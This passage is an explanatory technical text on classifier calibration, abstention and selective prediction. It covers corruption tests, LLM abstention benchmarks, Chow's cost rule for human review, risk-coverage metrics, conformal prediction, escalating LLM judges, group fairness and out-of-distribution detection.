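Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. They used 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random features. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using four image collections with 10 to 45 categories.

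They then corrupted the test images in three ways, each at five levels. Artificial clouds and their shadows covered from about 20% to all of the image. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector. Motion blur smeared the image sideways, by 3 pixels at the lowest level and 21 at the highest. Each image's correct label stayed the same.

| Test images | Accuracy, all encoders | Calibration error, satellite-trained | Calibration error, photograph-trained |
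| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, level 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Lower accuracy was unavoidable, since nobody can classify ground hidden by thick cloud. Confidence should have fallen with accuracy, but almost every classifier became overconfident. At the highest cloud level, the satellite-trained classifiers averaged roughly 70% confidence, while only about 15% of their answers were right.

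Calibration on clean images was also a poor predictor of which classifier would stay well calibrated on cloudy images. The classifier built on the Swin-Tiny encoder had the highest calibration error on clean images (0.064) but the lowest at cloud level 3 (0.09). The error of the classifier built on TerraMind rose from 0.027 to 0.51.

The satellite-trained encoders had the larger average calibration error at every level of every corruption. Their internal numbers changed less when the image was corrupted, which may be why the classifiers on top of them stayed highly confident. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because the two groups also differed in design and size, and because one satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of those they analysed even though its internal numbers changed little.

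Temperature scaling made almost no difference. The researchers chose $T$ on 400 clean images per collection, as a developer with no cloudy images would. At cloud level 3, the average calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the other group. Choosing $T$ on cloudy images might have helped with clouds, but a developer would have had to expect them, and a value that suits heavy cloud would make the scores on clean images far too low.

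Ensembles helped a little at cloud level 3, where they reduced the calibration error for 11 of the 15 encoders tested, but never by more than 0.093. At level 5 they made it worse for six. This was a weak test of ensembles, because each one consisted of five simple classifiers on top of the same encoder, so all five lost whatever information the encoder lost under cloud. Ensembles of separately trained networks might have done better, as they did in the 2019 comparison. A third method, which replaced the simple classifier with a statistical model called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

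The researchers also withheld the least confident 10% of each classifier's answers and measured accuracy on the rest. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as corruption grew. Withholding answers slightly lowered accuracy for the random baseline under cloud and for three satellite-trained encoders under noise, because the withheld answers were right more often than the released ones.

Part of this fall is arithmetic, because when only 15% of answers are right, withholding a tenth of them can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every withheld answer is wrong. But the ranking also got worse. A measure of ranking quality that covers every possible cut-off, and is 0 when all the errors rank below all the correct answers, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3. Under motion blur, where accuracy stayed much higher, it still reached 0.148.

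The corruptions were artificial, and further training of the encoders might change the results. But a developer who had tested these classifiers only on clean images would have seen good accuracy and calibration, with no sign of how they would perform in cloudy weather. Lehmann and colleagues suggest a form of novelty detection that looks for warnings in the encoder's internal numbers instead of the confidence score.

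### A video with most of its frames removed

Removing evidence is another way to test a confidence score. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, with either 15 to 18 frames from each video or six. With six frames, the model's average stated confidence fell only slightly, from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz also used a separate prompt to read the probabilities the model gave to the five answer letters, and the average top probability rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

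In one video, a brown dog holds a white dog down with its paws. The model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 when given all the frames, but chose a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70 when given six.

Ortiz concludes that the model "does not 'know when it does not know'", comparing the small drop in confidence with the 67% cut in frames. The drop should instead be compared with the change in accuracy, because confidence should follow accuracy and not the number of frames. The share of wrong answers rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, so stated confidence and accuracy both fell by about 3 or 4 points. With a cut-off of 0.71, the system answered fewer questions (53.7% instead of 63.7%), and its error rate on the questions it answered stayed at about 9%, so the cut-off worked as intended. It would also have withheld the wrong answer about the dogs.

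The stronger evidence comes from two further conditions, in which the six frames all came from one half of the video.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average top probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 |

With only the first half, accuracy fell by 5 points and confidence by 1, so overconfidence nearly doubled, from about 5 points to 9. This is still a failure, but a much milder one than under cloud. Most of the questions could evidently still be answered from a few frames.

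### Questions without a right answer

Some questions have no right answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a language model has to avoid both giving wrong answers to good questions and answering questions that nobody should answer as they stand. Its tests show that different signals identify these two kinds of error, so a single cut-off on confidence in the answer can't catch both.

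*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, unknown answers or missing facts. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at declining to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, and some gave a definite answer after reasoning that expressed doubt. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but their answers often don't state when it has none.

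Those models are now old. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". One version listed the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

On average, models abstained 5 percentage points more often in the second version, whereas a model that recognised the missing answer would abstain far more often. Abstention rates differed much more between models. With the right answer available, one model never abstained and Astra abstained 63% of the time. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the largest increases, about 11 points each. These were the only increases that the researchers could clearly distinguish from chance.

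Astra's caution helped somewhat. Judging by the published figures, when it chose an answer from a list that included the right one, it was right about nine times in ten. But when the list didn't include the right answer, it still chose a wrong one about a quarter of the time.

Each question concerns a specific finding from one paper. A model that has never learned the finding can't detect whether the right answer is on the list, so it has the same grounds to abstain in both versions. The small increases could therefore reflect gaps in knowledge as well as failures to use knowledge, and the test doesn't separate the two.

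When AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, refuse a task also matters. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. How well a model completed tasks was only weakly related to how well it declined them.

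Some agents recognised the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel first and then find no suitable seat. It would then report that it could not complete the booking, when the traveller already had no flight.

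## Setting the threshold for automatic decisions

A classifier's designers must decide how confident it has to be before its decisions are applied automatically. A higher threshold prevents more errors but sends more cases to people, so the best level depends on how serious the errors are and how much work the reviews take. C. K. Chow worked out how to weigh the two in a 1970 paper, which Doku credits with formalising the trade-off.

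### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and a review by a person costs 5, in whatever unit suits the business. Assume also that the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers are not. If the classifier is calibrated and its confidence in an answer is $p$, acting on that answer has an expected cost of $100(1-p)$. The system should decide alone when this is less than the cost of a review:

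$$100(1-p) < 5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.95$$

For any error cost $C_e$ and review cost $C_r$, the threshold is $1 - C_r/C_e$, so only the ratio of the two costs matters. Hendrickx and colleagues also allow correct decisions to have a cost. If each correct decision cost 1, perhaps for computing time, the threshold in this example would rise slightly, to 0.96.

Now take 1,000 cases that fall into three groups by confidence.

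| Confidence | Cases | Errors | Cost if the system decides | Cost if a person reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 800 | 8 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 12 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 24 | 2,400 | 400 |

The system should decide the 800 cases and leave the other 200 to the reviewer. A threshold of 0.95 does this, and the next table compares it with the alternatives. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides by itself, and selective error is the error rate among those cases.

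| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Selective error | Reviews | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 44 | 4.4% | 0 | 4,400 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 20 | 2.2% | 80 | 2,400 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Everything reviewed | 0% | 0 | None | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 600 in review costs and saves 1,200 in error costs. Reviewing the remaining 800 cases would add 4,000 to prevent 8 errors, or 500 per error prevented, five times the cost of an error. If a review cost 15 instead of 5, Chow's rule would give a threshold of 0.85. The system should then also decide the cases with a confidence of 0.90, for a total cost of 3,200, even though its selective error would be higher.

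The rule depends on calibration, which often fails on unusual inputs. Suppose 20 correctly classified cases among the 800 are replaced by unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets wrong with a confidence of 0.99. The group then contains 28 errors instead of 8, which raises selective error at 0.95 from 1.0% to 3.5%. None of the thresholds in the table catches any of the 20, so each total rises by 2,000, to 6,400 with no threshold, 4,400 at 0.80 and 3,800 at 0.95.

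A threshold above 0.99 would catch the 20 unfamiliar inputs, but only by sending all 800 cases to the reviewer. That would raise the total to 5,000 and be worthwhile only if the group contained more than 40 errors. A check that picked out just those 20 inputs would add 100 in reviews and save 2,000, but it would have to use something other than the confidence score.

### When some mistakes cost more

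Chow's rule, as given above, treats every error as equally serious. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for which that assumption would be a mistake. It labels scientific peer reviews as written by a person, written by a person and polished by AI, or generated entirely by AI. With a threshold of 0.80, it decided 79% of reviews by itself and was right about 94.7% of those.

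The threshold mainly reduced how often the classifier mislabelled purely human reviews as polished. Without a threshold, it made this error on 35% of human reviews. It labelled only 0.66% of human reviews as fully AI-generated, which is a much more serious error because it amounts to an accusation.

The thresholds for automatic decisions depend on the costs of errors and of human checks. Let $p$ be the probability that AI generated a review, and suppose a false accusation costs 500, missing an AI-generated review costs 50 and a check by a person costs 5. The system should accuse automatically only if $500(1-p) < 5$, which means $p > 0.99$. It should clear a review automatically only if $50p < 5$, which means $p < 0.10$. A person should check everything in between. A single confidence threshold of 0.80 would allow an automatic accusation at $p = 0.80$, at an expected cost of 100, to avoid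 a check that costs 5.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses systems with two thresholds and a limited number of human reviews. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a human review prevents the most expected harm when $p$ is 0.5, so reviewers should start with the cases closest to 0.5. If one kind of error is more harmful, that point moves. In the peer-review example, accusing and clearing have the same expected harm at $p = 500/550$, or about 0.91, so reviewers with little time should start with the cases closest to 0.91, in which AI probably did write the peer review.

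The best threshold also depends on how success is measured. Muric and Minton's main formula counts the positive cases that the system or the reviewer correctly identifies. A false accusation doesn't reduce that count, so the formula gives no basis for choosing an upper threshold. Muric and Minton mention weighting each type of error by how serious it is, but leave this to future work.

New conditions can also change one kind of error more than another. Sem-Detect found 91% of AI-generated reviews, but only 67% when the reviews came from AI models absent from its training data. The share of its AI-generated labels that were correct rose from 93% to 97%. This is fairly safe when false accusations are the most harmful error, but a cancer test that changed in the same way would miss more cancers, its most harmful error.

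With more than two categories, each can have its own threshold, $1 - C_r/C_k$, where $C_k$ is the cost of wrongly choosing category $k$. But some costs are hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of deciding when an autopilot should hand control back to the driver, and they prefer to set a target error rate. Even so, with calibrated scores, any threshold implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review. A threshold of 0.95, for instance, implies that an error is 20 times as bad as a review.

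### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective error at every level of coverage. The 1,000-case example gives three points on the curve: 1.0% error at 80% coverage, 2.2% at 92% and 4.4% at 100%. Designers can use the curve to see how much work the system could take over at an error rate they would accept.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with an ideal one, in which every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The example system is right 95.6% of the time, so with ideal scores it could decide 95.6% of cases without an error. Real systems fall short because some errors can't be predicted from the input, the model may be too simple, its scores may rank answers badly, and conditions may change after training. A small test set also makes the curve uncertain.

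Rabanser and Papernot also found that rescaling the scores, for example by temperature scaling, does little to improve the curve because it rarely changes the ranking of the answers. Rescaling can still help a designer who uses Chow's rule, which compares the score itself with a ratio of costs.

Researchers often reduce the whole curve to one number so that they can compare methods. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, as a popular choice. For $N$ cases sorted from most to least confident, it is

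$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. A lower value is better.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this measure gives too much weight to a few confident errors. If the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong, $R_1$ is 100%, $R_2$ is at least 50%, and so on. That error adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking. In one of the paper's comparisons, a method with higher accuracy and better ranking had a worse AURC because of a few of its 446 errors. Those few errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset.

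Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors at each threshold by the total number of cases, instead of by only those the system decides. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, is the average share of cases in which the system acts on a wrong answer. An error at the top of the ranking then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. When they switched to this measure, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets.

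*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two confidence scores come from the same classifier, and so have the same accuracy, AUGRC always agrees with the simpler ranking measure described earlier, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. In that case, AUGRC adds no independent evidence about which score is better.

The area under a risk–coverage curve can also hide how a system performs at the threshold a designer will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that one policy can do better than another at coverages of 50% to 70%, do worse at 80%, and still have the better area. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk–coverage curves even though one makes its costlier errors with more confidence. Areas are useful for developing methods, but a designer choosing between two systems for a particular job should compare their costs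 at the intended thresholds.

### A guaranteed error rate

The selective error of 1.0% in the example comes from only 8 errors, so the true rate could easily be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm accounts for this. The developer supplies $m$ labelled cases, a target error rate, and a small acceptable probability $\delta$ that the true error rate exceeds that target. The algorithm works as follows.

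1. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence.
2. It tries a cut-off near the middle and counts the $n$ cases above it and the $k$ errors among them.
3. It calculates the highest true error rate $b$ that is still plausible given those counts.
4. If $b$ is below the target, it tries a lower cut-off to gain coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

It halves the search range each time, so it needs about $\log_2 m$ attempts. The bound $b$ is the solution of

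$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. The right side divides $\delta$ by the number of attempts, since each attempt is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample.

If the example's 1,000 cases are the labelled sample and $\delta$ is 0.05, the 8 errors in 800 give a bound of about 2.3%. The developer can therefore promise only that the error rate is no more than about 2.3%, even though the measured rate is 1.0%. With ten times as many cases and the same measured rate, the bound would be about 1.3%.

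Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on standard image collections with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, with a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 79% of new pictures automatically, with an error rate of 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with a target of 2%, it classified only 21% automatically. Across 38 combinations of network, task and target, the error rate on new pictures never exceeded the bound. The networks are now old, but the algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

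The guarantee assumes that labelled and future cases are drawn independently from the same source. If the labelled sample included the 20 unfamiliar inputs, their errors would raise the bound, though the algorithm could not identify which inputs had caused them. If such inputs began to arrive only after the developer had set the threshold, the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also covers the average over all the cases the system decides, so the error rate could be much higher in some subset of them.

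### Conformal prediction

A classifier can also return several possible categories instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction builds a set of categories that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

Suppose the shop from earlier sections wants sets that contain the right category 90% of the time. Its developers would take these steps.

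1. They collect 99 labelled messages that the model did not see in training, called calibration cases.
2. For each message, they subtract the model's share for the right category from 1. A result near 0 means the model favoured the right category, and a result near 1 means it did not.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new message, they include every category for which 1 minus the share is at most 0.80, meaning every category with a share of at least 0.20.

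The general rule for $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is to take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest result. This works because, if the new message resembles the calibration messages, its result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among the 99 calibration results, and so has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest.

The billing message from earlier had shares of 0.66 for billing, 0.24 for delivery and 0.10 for returns, so its set would be billing and delivery. The message about the damaged fence had 0.19, 0.64 and 0.17, so its set would contain only delivery. None of the shop's categories is right for the fence message, even though its smaller set makes it look like the clearer case. The 90% guarantee covers such messages only if the calibration cases included them in the same proportion, and they would then count towards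 the 10% of misses.

Researchers call the 90% "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a system decides by itself. The guarantee applies to the average over all messages. The sets could contain the right answer for 95% of 800 ordinary messages and only 70% of 200 difficult ones, and the average would still be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for each input without further assumptions about the data.

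The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a given sample will be between about 87% and 93% roughly two-thirds of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stricter in this respect because it holds for the developer's own sample with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

A developer who wants to control errors among automatic decisions has to measure them directly. Suppose the shop acts automatically whenever a set contains a single category. If 600 of 1,000 messages get a single category, and the other 400 get larger sets that always contain the right answer, then all 100 misses are among the 600, and the error rate for automatic decisions is 16.7%.

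Doku describes newer conformal methods that control other kinds of error or adjust to data that change over time. Doku also warns that recalibrating a threshold can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, as in the film-rating test described earlier, where the errors came from changes over time.

### A cheap judge that passes on its doubts

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, for instance by choosing the better of two. Because a strong judge is expensive, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested whether a cheap one could decide most cases and escalate the rest. The cheap judge, JEV, returns only a verdict and a probability for each option. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6.

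JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the system averaged the two results. If the average confidence was at least 0.9, the system kept JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing that verdict. The researchers chose the 0.9 threshold using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before testing the system on 1,610 others.

| Pairs | Escalated | System's accuracy | GPT-6 alone | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
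| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 31% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The escalated pairs included 85% of JEV's errors. The system could beat GPT-6 because the two judges often make different mistakes, and among the pairs JEV kept, it was right about some that GPT-6 would have got wrong. The overall figures mostly reflect RewardBench, where JEV is about as accurate as GPT-6. JudgeBench tests harder questions of correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. On JudgeBench, the system escalated most pairs and saved only a third of the fee. It was also slightly less accurate than GPT-6, though the difference could be due to chance.

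The arrangement worked less well when style was misleading. In a further test, each wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% when both answers had the same style to 76.6% on these pairs, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Of JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong on these pairs, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was the more elaborate one.

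With a threshold of 0.9, the system was one point less accurate than GPT-6 on the misleading pairs. A threshold of 0.99 closed the gap, but the system then escalated 76% of the pairs. For general free-text answers without a reference to check them against, no threshold would have helped, because JEV's confidence did not distinguish its errors from its correct answers. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. The two other models tested on the same answers, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, were right 54% and 56% of the time, so escalating to either would have helped little.

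Choosing a threshold from a small sample is risky even without misleading answers. Li and colleagues first used the lowest threshold that kept the system's accuracy on the labelled pairs no more than two percentage points below the stronger judge's. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, this rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The system then did 4.8 points worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs.

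Their improved rule uses a pessimistic estimate of the difference. For each of $n$ labelled pairs, $d$ is 1 if only the system is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold is acceptable if

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of these values and $s_d$ their standard deviation. Suppose that on 100 pairs the system makes two errors that the stronger judge avoids, and avoids none that the stronger judge makes. The average is −0.02, which the original rule accepts. The pessimistic estimate is −0.043, so the improved rule requires a higher threshold.

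The researchers compared the rules by drawing many small samples from their own data. With about 100 labels, the improved rule reduced the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced that chance to less than 1%. Every sample came from the same pool, so the simulation couldn't test how well the rule would perform on new kinds of work.

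A live test on two new sets of questions, both difficult for JEV, gave better evidence. The researchers set aside 100 pairs from each set, with the labels that came with the questions, and applying the rule to them gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On 570 other pairs, the system and GPT-6 were each right 90.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone. The system escalated 74% of the pairs and cost 76% as much as GPT-6, so most of the saving was lost. Local labels kept the threshold from being too low, but they couldn't make JEV more useful on these questions.

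This procedure limits the loss of accuracy without assigning a cost to errors. A designer who knew the costs could instead use Chow's rule, with the cost of referring a case to GPT-6 set to its fee plus the expected cost of its mistakes.

### Unequal effects on groups

A threshold can raise average accuracy and still leave some groups further behind. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which classifiers are known to learn shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers withheld more answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate.

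In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. When it answered for only half the pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of photographs that the classifier sorts by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

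In another dataset, the classifier looks for fluid around a lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because they may still be undiagnosed and untreated. Withholding more answers raised accuracy for this group at some thresholds and lowered it at others.

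Jones and colleagues attribute the pattern to how confidence is distributed within each group. They prove that for many symmetric distributions, withholding answers lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts below 50%. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of a group's cases right and 60 wrong, and the wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. A threshold might then withhold 25 right answers and 30 wrong ones, leaving 15 right and 30 wrong. Accuracy would fall from 40% to 33%, and a higher threshold for this group could lower it further.

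Training models to minimise the error in the worst group, instead of the average error, can reduce the problem. When the researchers did this, accuracy became more equal across groups and withholding answers helped every group. The method needs training data that record which group each case belongs to, but this information is often unavailable.

A threshold may withhold answers from some groups more often than others, even if the remaining decisions are equally accurate across groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that passing uncertain cases to people is not neutral, because models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) give an algorithm that adjusts an existing classifier to meet limits on both abstention and differences between groups. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data,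 and they prove guarantees for finite samples.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually check such methods only on broad groups, even though abstaining based on confidence can affect small subgroups most. Its own method uses evidence from the broader group when a subgroup has little data, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer.

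Conformal prediction raises a similar problem. Requiring its sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group, an obvious way to make them fair, can increase the differences between groups. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave such sets to people who then made the decisions. The differences between groups were larger than with sets that met the target only on average. Sets of equal size for each group reduced the differences. This is probably because groups that are harder to classify need larger sets to reach the same rate, and larger sets help people less.

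## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

In the last section's example, a confidence threshold could not separate the 20 unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones because the classifier gave both the same scores. Novelty detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution detection, checks whether an input resembles the training data, regardless of which category it seems to belong to.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from looking for low confidence. The shop's message "Where is my money?" is familiar but ambiguous, so the model's confidence is low. The complaint about the damaged fence is unfamiliar, but the model's confidence is 0.64. A threshold of 0.6 could therefore withhold the familiar message and release the fence complaint.

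Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found two problems with using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar pictures in classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. Some ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label fits, and the classifiers were unsure about them. When one of these pictures was compared with a picture from a new category, uncertainty was higher for the new picture only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which were new to them, as about ordinary photographs.

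### Novelty and error

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many errors, because classifiers also get familiar inputs wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 950 familiar inputs and 20 of 50 new inputs wrong. Flagging every new input would catch 20 of the 60 errors and withhold 30 correct answers.

A model can correctly classify an input unlike its training data if the features it learned still apply. A model trained on photographs of cats may recognise a drawing of a cat, and one trained on scans from one hospital may work on scans from another. Li and colleagues point out that designers often want a model to handle such changes rather than flag them.

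Classifiers also make many errors on inputs that closely resemble their training data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 more pictures from the same collection. The network misclassified 708 of them, including 133 in which it confused cats with dogs. Because the training data contained thousands of cats and dogs, a novelty detector could not be expected to flag those 133 pictures.

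### Softmax and energy scores

The usual baseline detector takes the highest softmax probability, which also serves as a confidence score, and flags an input if that probability is below a cut-off. Researchers often compare detectors by setting the cut-off so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then counting how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. Li and colleagues did this for 14 ImageNet models. With softmax and similar scores, more than 60% of the unfamiliar inputs passed on average.

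Softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores, but the energy score keeps it:

$$E = -\ln \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

A lower energy suggests a more familiar input. The billing message, with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, has an energy of −2.42, and the fence message, with raw scores of 0.3, 1.5 and 0.2, has an energy of −1.95. If each of the fence message's raw scores were 7 lower, its energy would rise to 5.05, and a detector could easily flag it.

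*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two real pictures, one from CIFAR-10 and one from a set of house numbers the network had not seen. Their softmax scores were nearly the same, at 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of new pictures, using energy instead of softmax reduced the share of new pictures mistaken for familiar ones from 51% to 33%.

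Energy is computed from the same raw scores as softmax, so it can fail on the same inputs. For example, a program that separates pedestrians from cyclists by speed might give "cyclist" a raw score equal to the speed in metres per second minus 3, and "pedestrian" a score of 0. The energy is then about −7 at 10 metres per second, the fastest speed in the training data, and −27 for a car at 30 metres per second. Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more familiar input, so the car seems more familiar than any cyclist in the training data.

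### Distance to training examples

Other detectors use the network's internal representation of an input, which is the list of numbers it computes before the raw scores. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have representations that are close together. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) measures the distance from a new input's representation to that of its $k$-th nearest training example and flags the input if that distance is too large.

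In an invented example, $k = 2$ and each message has two internal numbers. The training data contain three billing messages at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3), three returns messages at (1, 6), (2, 6) and (2, 4), and three delivery messages at (7, 1), (8, 1) and (7, 2). The developers find that 95% of other familiar messages have their second-nearest training example within a distance of 1.5, so they use 1.5 as the cut-off.

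| Message | Position | Two nearest examples | Distance to second nearest | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing question | (2, 2) | Billing, billing | 1.0 | Familiar |
| "Where is my money?" | (2, 3.5) | Billing, returns | 0.5 | Familiar |
| Damaged fence | (10, 5) | Delivery, delivery | 4.5 | New |

The ambiguous message is the closest of the three to the training data, and its neighbours disagree about the category. The fence message's neighbours agree, but they are far away. (The published method also scales every list of numbers to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

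A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input is from the average of each category, adjusting for how much the training examples vary in each direction. If plotted billing messages vary a lot from left to right but little from top to bottom, a message 3 units to the right of their average is less unusual than one 3 units above it.

Distances help only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new input from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a picture of an airplane, cat or truck only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

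### Likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for errors directly instead of looking for novelty. Their ideal score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ measures how common inputs like $x$ are among those the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ does the same for those it gets wrong. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score lets fewer errors through while withholding the same share of correct answers.

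Nobody knows the two quantities exactly, so one version of the method estimates their ratio from distances. If $u$ is the distance to nearby examples that the classifier got right and $v$ is the distance to nearby examples that it got wrong, the score is $\ln(v/u)$. An input with $u = 0.5$ and $v = 2$ scores 1.39, which favours releasing the answer, and reversing the distances gives −1.39. If the fence message were 4.5 from the nearest correct example and 4.4 from the nearest error, it would score −0.02, which is almost no evidence either way. Because the score depends only on the ratio of the distances, the method may need a separate novelty check for inputs that are far from both kinds of example.

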